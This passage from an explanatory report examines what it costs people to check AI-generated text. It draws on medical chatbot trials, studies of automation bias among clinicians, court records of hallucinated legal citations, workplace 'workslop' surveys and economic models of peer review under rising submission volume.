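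Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with an incomplete description of the symptoms and added more later in only seven of those. Models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer.

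Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7 per cent were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number. But some participants noticed when a conversation had gone wrong and redirected it.

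The gap between the models' average of 94.9 per cent when working alone and the 34.5 per cent for people using them probably exaggerates how much accuracy fell when people used the chatbot. An answer counted as right if it named any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone could improve its chances by listing more. The question about the level of care allowed only one choice, so it gives a fairer comparison. On that question, the gap was at least 12 percentage points on average, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

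Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants who used it scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 per cent of cases, but their scores on that task were unrelated to those of real people in the same scenarios.

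The trial ran from August to October 2024, so it does not measure what people can do with a current chatbot. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. They are also more widely available. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users can access, performs about as well as the company's frontier models on a set of health tests. But tests of this kind did not predict the trial's outcome. Only another trial with real users could show whether the improvement carries over.

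### Trust in inaccurate answers

People choose badly among a model's suggestions partly because accurate and inaccurate advice can look alike. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants read answers to medical questions without being told who wrote them. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest, which were of either high or low accuracy.

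Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The inaccurate answers had slightly higher averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were also willing to act on the inaccurate advice. Quality did affect their ratings somewhat, since the accurate AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most measures.

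The study used answers from 2024 or earlier, and people who read advice on a screen may be less careful than people who are ill. Still, it is direct evidence against the idea that readers can spot bad medical text at a glance. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, one participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld some information and used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This is a sensible check, but the user has to know which details should matter.

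### Doctors and clinical tools

In a trial that Wu and colleagues ran on the NOHARM cases, doctors did write plans that scored significantly higher when they had access to AI. The 101 participants were US physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

The physicians still scored lower than the best models alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 in the cases where they used it, and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's, because each included recommendations that the other missed. Part of this potential gain comes from the scoring method, which rewards completeness, and doctors sometimes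 have good reasons to keep a plan short.

Expertise probably explains some of the difference between the two trials' results, because a doctor knows which details to give the model and can recognise a bad suggestion. But neither trial can isolate the effect of expertise, and the trials also differ in their tasks and in their models, which are about two years apart. They therefore don't establish that chatbots help experts but not the public.

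A narrower tool, which looks for problems in prescriptions, hallucinated less when it was given information from the drugs' package inserts. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested the tool first with only the model's memory and then with the inserts. Without the inserts, it gave 101 warnings about 213 prescriptions. Human reviewers judged 42 of those warnings to be hallucinations, including 19 errors about doses and 16 invented drug interactions. With the inserts, 10 of 94 warnings were hallucinations.

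Eight of those ten concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. A pharmacist would have to compare several inserts to catch most of the remaining errors. These figures do not measure how many real problems the system missed.

### From written cases to patient outcomes

The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, reviews recent comparisons of doctors and AI. It concludes that the best models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks, but that most of the studies use written cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

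Studies that use written cases, or vignettes, grade the answers but do not measure what happens to patients. An unsafe answer injures a patient only if the patient acts on it, nobody intervenes in time, and the mistake matters for that illness. Suppose that 10 per cent of answers are unsafe, a third of patients follow them, a doctor or pharmacist catches half of the resulting mistakes, and one in ten of the rest causes an injury. One consultation in 600 would then lead to an injury. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured most of the real rates for chatbots.

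Relying on a chatbot can also be riskier in real care than in a vignette. Patients leave out symptoms, as Bean and colleagues found, and may be frightened or in pain. Their condition changes, so a reply that was reasonable in the morning can be dangerous by evening. Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what the patient would have done without it. Even a mediocre one may help someone who would have ignored chest pain, but a good one may leave a patient worse off if it replaces a call to a doctor.

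To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to have or not have access to a chatbot, then track their health. Serious injuries are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. If 1 per cent of patients normally suffered serious harm and a chatbot reduced this to 0.8 per cent, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. By the time researchers had recruited and followed them, the company would probably have replaced the model.

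## Experiments and surveys: what checking costs people and what they miss

Researchers used an answer key, a database or a panel of doctors to find most of the errors described so far. An ordinary reader has only the text and whatever time they can spare. Checking whether the text is reliable involves several separate tasks, some of which take longer as the text grows, while others depend more on what the reader already knows.

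### The parts of a check

Suppose a report to a town council states that lower speed limits "cut child road injuries by 40 per cent" and cites a study (both are invented). A councillor who wants to rely on this first has to identify the cause, the group of people and the number in the claim. They then have to find the study, read it and judge whether it supports the claim, since injuries may also have fallen in towns that kept their old limits. The hardest task is noticing what the report leaves out, such as a larger study that found no effect.

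| Part of the check | What makes it take longer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claims | More text | Careful reading |
| Locating the sources | More references | Access to a database |
| Reading the sources | More or longer sources | Time and some background |
| Judging support | More claims, harder methods | Expertise |
| Noticing what is absent | A larger literature outside the text | Expertise |

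Celik and Al-Hashimi argue in *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) that length alone is a poor guide to how much work a text takes to check. Locating 40 sources takes about twice as long as locating 20, and a patient assistant can do it, but noticing a missing study can be as hard for a one-page memo as for a long report. A short answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, and a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes.

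Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, divides the checking of scientific papers in a similar way and argues that most of the effort often goes into judging validity, which is whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer can form a first impression of a paper's novelty from the abstract, but has to trace the whole argument to judge its validity. Prose makes this harder because it records only some of the links between claims and evidence that the author worked out. Each reader has to reconstruct the rest, and if a language model wrote the text, nobody may have worked them out.

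The author does this work once, but every reader who checks the text has to repeat it. If an author spent an hour linking the claims to the passages that support them, and this saved 50 readers ten minutes each, the readers would save more than eight hours in total. Ma therefore proposes that papers come with "blueprints", which are maps of their claims, evidence and assumptions. These should help with honest work, but a model can also generate a plausible map, and a reader would still have to open the sources to find out whether the links are real.

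In interviews for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people who work with evidence from animal studies in drug development described the same shift in effort from finding to checking. AI made writing database queries much faster, but one participant still spent the most time reading the papers those queries returned. Invented publications and inaccurate summaries created more checking, and another participant stopped using AI to find literature for this reason. A third never relied on a single AI tool, because it might miss relevant studies. Opening every cited source would not reveal those omissions.

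### Forty references, two of them invented

Locating sources is the easiest part of checking to quantify. Suppose a report has 40 references, two of which do not exist, and a reader checks ten at random. The chance that both invented references are among the 30 left unchecked is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56 per cent, so the reader finds at least one only 44 per cent of the time. The table assumes that each check takes five minutes.

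| References checked | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding both | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 44% | 6% | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 76% | 24% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 31 | 95% | 60% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Sampling works much better on a report with many invented references. If ten of the 40 references were invented, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. But Zhao and colleagues found in their audit that invented references mostly appear in small numbers among genuine ones, which makes them harder to catch by sampling.

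Five minutes is enough to confirm that a source exists, but not to read it. If it took half an hour to read each source and judge whether it supports the report, the full check would take 20 hours.

Total checking time also grows with the number of readers. If 20 people each checked ten references, they would spend nearly 17 hours in total, five times as long as one complete check, and about 11 of them would find nothing wrong. At least one person would almost certainly find an invented reference, but that would help the rest only if they heard about it.

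### How much checking is worth the time

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings it draws on, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst does better if only time is measured, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

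Lijo models the choice as a search. A share q of drafts contain an error, and the longer the reader looks, the less likely an error is to remain unfound. It takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, R minutes to repair it, and c minutes to deal with the consequences if it slips through. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R)

and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†) minutes.

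With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85 per cent. If one draft in ten is wrong, the reader should spend about 12 minutes on each and will miss errors in 0.85 per cent of drafts. A reader who believes that only one draft in a hundred is wrong will stop within a minute and miss ten times as many. Stopping early saves about 12 minutes per draft but adds about 46 minutes of work later.

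In this model, a more accurate AI saves the reader time but doesn't reduce the number of errors missed, because a reader who expects fewer errors checks less carefully. This holds until q falls below the threshold at which checking stops being worthwhile. To be 95 per cent confident that q is below the threshold, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, lowers both the number missed and the total cost.

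The exact results depend on a draft having at most one error that matters and on the reader finding errors at a steady rate. The model also assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error, which isn't true of a reader who lacks the expertise to recognise it. But misplaced trust still leads readers to check too little in the more general version of the model, and experiments with doctors give some evidence of its effects.

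### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount the evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to do something because the system did not suggest it.

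*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

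| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The study also tested ratings of images, which a reader cannot check against a source as they could a sentence.

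Pathologists and other experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples were less easily swayed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts moved their estimates across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The paper divides the 38 by all 560 assessments to get an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. Because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, the experts must have given in to more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice they received. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

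People also seem to defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, automation bias is strongest where checking takes the most effort, and part of what looks like blind trust may be a reasonable wish to avoid that effort.

### Whether visible sources help

Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing, although they should help readers reject it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a language model that had searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

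The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the cases where the model and the physician disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

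The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize whether the citations appeared to give support. A physician who already found the wrong answer tempting may have read the source generously. Still, these physicians had just looked at and judged the sources, which is more checking than most readers do, and 15 of the 23 who thought they saw support gave up a correct answer.

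When most of the physicians rating a question thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer, the answer was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent otherwise. Citations therefore help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but they offer little protection against wrong answers that appear to have support.

Explanations have not reliably solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Withholding doubtful advice worked better in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63 per cent of the time alone, 53 per cent with the AI's predictions, and 62 per cent when the system withheld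 its uncertain predictions. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had, so abstention has a drawback here, as it did in the NOHARM cases.

None of these experiments tested a plain warning about how often the AI is wrong. Lijo tested one on a language model, which reviewed AI-written briefs and could check up to nine figures in each against company filings. When Lijo told the model the drafts' true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Accurate warnings might help people too, but people may forget a warning or stop heeding it after a run of good drafts.

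### Time on the clock

Checking does not always cancel the time a language model saves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access spent 519 seconds per case and had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 565 seconds and 74 per cent for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* summarises a later trial of patient management in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

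Speed can also come from checking too little. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI would do it badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have seen little reason to be careful in an experiment where mistakes had no consequences.

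In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, reviewing and redoing the models' work takes up most of the time they appear to save. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper puts the speedup for GPT-5 at between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, which means 11 to 28 per cent less time. By Lijo's calculation, review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect, so reviewing a task takes about 28 per cent as long as doing it by hand. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should leave less to redo, but they won't shorten the review unless their work is also easier to check or the expert checks less of it.

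### What scientists report

Surveys cover many more people and tasks than experiments do, and most AI users who answer them say they save time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in the US and UK, and the average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all the scientists is probably lower.

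Checking takes up a substantial part of the time AI saves. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. According to an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), the share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean testing it in a laboratory.

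It isn't clear whether the scientists subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings. If they didn't, a scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a net saving of five and a quarter hours. Either way, most of those who reported savings seem to save time overall.

The size of the saving is uncertain. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google, which sells AI, employs many of the researchers. The scientists also had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI.

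The wording of a question can also inflate the answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, asked users how much time they expected to save but offered only positive options. It therefore also reported answers to questions that let users say they had saved no time. Two-thirds of users said that the tool greatly reduced the time they needed to understand documents, and only 5 per cent said that it took the same time or more. Many of the same users asked for clearer links between the tool's text and its sources, so they might have spent some of the saved time checking if the tool had made that easier.

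Usage records don't rely on people's memory, but they show only part of the checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction or clarification, and did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. These figures would not include checks made outside ChatGPT, such as opening a cited paper in another window.

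Average time savings also hide large differences between people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. But the 9 per cent of workers who reported saving at least eight hours accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

### Workslop

Someone who saves time with AI may leave the checking to a colleague, and a survey of AI users will miss the time that colleague spends. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed recipients and introduced the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that is polished but empty. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took an average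 of two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

These two amounts are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be more than $22 million a year. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month each.

The hours behind these amounts are less reliable than the precise totals suggest. Respondents to the online survey, in August and September 2025, estimated from memory how long they had spent on each incident, and people can easily remember an irritating incident as longer than it was. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result, and its infographic about the survey promotes its platform as a way to get real gains from AI. Still, the respondents probably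 did not imagine the whole problem, since 53 per cent of them admitted that some of the work they send may be workslop (UNLEASH, 2025).

Only part of the two hours is due to AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told AB magazine that recipients spend about 20 minutes more on each incident than they would have if the sender had not used AI. About a sixth of the reported time is therefore extra, which would reduce the $186 to about $31 and the $9 million to about $1.5 million. The 20 minutes also depends on respondents' guesses about how long they would have spent on a hypothetical version made without AI. If the figure is roughly right and the recipient caught every error, a sender who saved half an hour by using AI would save the two of them ten minutes overall.

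## Institutional records and economic models: when volume exceeds checking

A lawyer who files a brief with invented cases leaves the checking to the opposing lawyers and the judge, just as a colleague who sends workslop leaves it to the recipient. The judge may then publish a decision about the invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has been collecting such decisions since April 2025.

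### What the court database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about.

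The tracker of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October and found 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and others record a warning or an order to explain. A separate tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

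New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But the counts for recent months are probably incomplete. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, while Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. Courts also take time to rule, so a 2026 decision may concern a brief written with a 2025 model.

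An experiment in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) casts some doubt on Charlotin's explanation. Researchers had language models write documents like those that had got people into trouble in court, then looked up more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, an average of 1.3 in a brief with 20, which was a higher rate than that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on lesser-known cases, which take longer to verify. Later models or better search tools may still account for the fall. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about such errors at length. People may also now be citing real cases for rulings the courts never made, which an opponent is less likely to notice.

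### Who should have checked

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist and quoted from them. The other side and the court questioned the cases, which the lawyers should have looked up themselves. The lawyers then stood by the cases and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name they had falsely used. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge punished them for defending the cases as well as for citing them.

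Correcting such a brief takes more than removing the bad citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

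Large firms, which have more people to check their work, make the same mistakes. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent New York firm, recently faced criticism for hallucinated citations. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger and one of its lawyers apologised for a filing with AI-generated errors and asked the court not to punish them. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

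A brief may go unchecked even when several lawyers are on the case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief in which the court itself discovered false citations. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but penalised only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations in that case. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

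Outside court, it may be nobody's job to look for errors. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, June 2026) reports that a publication about AI by the consulting firm KPMG contained many hallucinations. KPMG should have checked it, since clients pay such a firm partly so that they don't have to look up every source themselves. Hale also relays a warning that citation hallucinations are rising. The warning comes from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text and benefits from such warnings, and a single report can't establish a trend.

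Readers of a news article have even less reason to check who is speaking. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom exists. They had names such as Sarah Chen and Javier Morales. One article mentioned police cameras, a subject the EFF might well comment on, but another was about a 3D model of a video game character. An editor could have caught the inventions with one email to the EFF. Instead, the EFF found them because its name was attached to the quotations, and if the organisation had been invented too, nobody would have been there to object.

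### Why these records cannot give a rate

All these cases came to light because somebody checked. We don't know how many filings, reports and articles went unchecked, so we can't say what share contain inventions. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to address this by checking every citation in a large sample, made up of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. In their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they report that about 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before generative AI, and that they detected no spike.

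This result doesn't rule out a real problem. If AI had added one invented citation per thousand, the defective share would have risen from 6.0 to 6.1 per cent, a change that ordinary variation could hide. Zhao and colleagues had an easier task with academic references because fewer than 2 per cent of those lacked a match.

Sobel, Liu and Park argue that hallucinations do not differ in form from other citation errors, and that courts should therefore not treat an error differently because AI made it. That seems fair as a rule for punishment, but a hallucinated citation can take the reader longer to check. Someone who finds the wrong case at a mistyped page number can usually find the right one by searching for the parties' names. If the case doesn't exist, the reader has to keep searching until it seems safe to conclude that there is nothing to find.

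Calculating a rate for AI-assisted filings would also require knowing which filings used AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. The same researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate by comparing complaints with filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI use was nearly certain, and with filings from before ChatGPT. If the estimate is roughly right, AI-assisted filings are common and only a tiny share of them lead to a decision about hallucinations. Many of the rest may be sound, but nobody has checked enough of them to know.

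### More submissions, reluctant reviewers

Scientific publishing has better figures on volume. The table combines the figures in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) with the latest arXiv counts from *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026).

| | Earlier period | Later period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million (2024) | 4.2 million (2025) | about 20% |
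| Springer Nature | – | 3.1 million (2025) | more than 30% |
| arXiv, full year | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 (2025) | 14.3% |
| arXiv, January to August | 181,595 (2025) | 230,322 (2026) | 26.8% |

For comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century.

Some of the new papers are surely good. In mathematics, where arXiv's listings rose by 33.5 per cent, AI can help with real proofs, and other people can check them. Nee and colleagues compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other fields that had closely tracked it until the end of 2025. In 2026, mathematics had 11.9 per cent more listings than predicted from the mix. The timing is consistent with models having become good enough for mathematicians to use routinely, but it doesn't rule out other causes. More submissions mean more work to check, but the count doesn't show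 how much of that work is slop.

Finding peer reviewers has become harder. According to industry figures that Achim cites, reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. An editor who needs three reviewers therefore has to send about 14 invitations instead of seven. But the number of invitations more than doubled in that time, so the number accepted did not fall and probably rose slightly. Demand for reviews grew much faster than reviewers could or would meet it. The trend began before ChatGPT. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015.

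Some reviewers have responded by handing the work to AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. It also reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting, though one month is too short to establish the cause.

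On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that they rose again in October, to 42,152. Because October is a day longer than September, submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with an average of nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

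The cap will probably have a small effect, because it allows 16 papers in eight months and hardly anyone writes that many. Nee and colleagues found that 3.80 per cent of authors in mathematics had at least five submissions between January and August 2026, up from 2.45 per cent a year earlier. Only 0.49 per cent had at least ten, up from 0.21 per cent. Authors who reach the cap can also have a co-author submit the third paper.

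### When good writing stops signalling good research

An editor facing twice as many papers has to decide quickly which ones deserve a reviewer's time, and the quality of the writing used to help. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied more than two million preprints for an article in Science. Naito reports their estimate that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on their field and background. Some of that increase may have other causes, since adopters may have differed from other authors in ways that also affected their output.

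Their other finding matters more to editors. According to Achim's summary, manuscripts with more sophisticated writing used to be more likely to be published eventually, but among those written with a language model's help, they are less likely to be. This may be because elaborate prose once took skill and time, which careful researchers were more likely to have or to spend. Now a model can produce it for anyone, and perhaps most readily for authors who let it write the whole text.

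Judging manuscripts by the quality of their prose was unfair to good researchers who write poor English, and they may have gained the most from the loss of that signal. But editors now know less about a manuscript before they send it out for review.

### Achim's model

Achim works out what this loss does to peer review. In the model, researchers know how good their work is but the editor does not. The editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, and decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers then choose what to submit. The editor wants to use the reviewers' time to establish as much reliable knowledge as possible.

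Suppose that a journal reviews long, ambitious papers thoroughly and short ones briefly. (The figures here are invented.) A thorough review is worth $600 more to a weak researcher than a brief one, but a long paper needs 40 extra pages, at $20 worth of effort each. Those pages cost $800, so the weak researcher submits a short paper. If AI cuts the cost to $5 a page, the extra pages cost only $200, and the weak researcher submits a long paper instead. The editor can restore the deterrent by demanding more than 120 extra pages, but somebody then has to review them. Achim proves that, as writing gets cheaper, maintaining a fixed difference in reward eventually takes more reviewer time than any budget can supply.

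The editor could instead make the long paper less attractive by giving strong work less scrutiny and weak work more. This wastes time, because an hour spent reviewing strong work establishes more knowledge. Suppose that an hour establishes three units of knowledge when spent on strong work and one when spent on weak work, and that reviewers offer hours in proportion to the average knowledge established per hour.

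| | Hours on strong work | Hours on weak work | Knowledge established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor can separate them | 80 | 20 | 260 |
| Editor cannot, same total hours | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Editor cannot, reviewers cut back | 38.5 | 38.5 | 154 |

An hour of review achieves 2.6 units on average in the first row and 2.0 in the second. Reviewers therefore cut their time from 100 hours to 77, which nearly doubles the loss.

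The model holds the number of researchers fixed. The loss comes entirely from the editor's inability to tell strong work from weak, and any harm from a flood of papers would add to it. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier writing would never reduce reviewing time or verified knowledge. It might increase both, because some good projects would become worth the effort. Achim calls the harmful case the verification bottleneck.

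The proof rests on six assumptions:

- Wider scope and deeper review both raise the expected value of what a review establishes.
- Reviewing work of unlimited scope or in unlimited depth takes unlimited time, if the review is to establish anything.
- Technology drives the cost of producing a paper of any given scope towards zero.
- Better researchers are more willing than weaker ones to take on extra scope in exchange for less review.
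- An extra hour of review establishes more when the research is better.
- Each additional hour costs reviewers more than the last, and AI does not change that cost.

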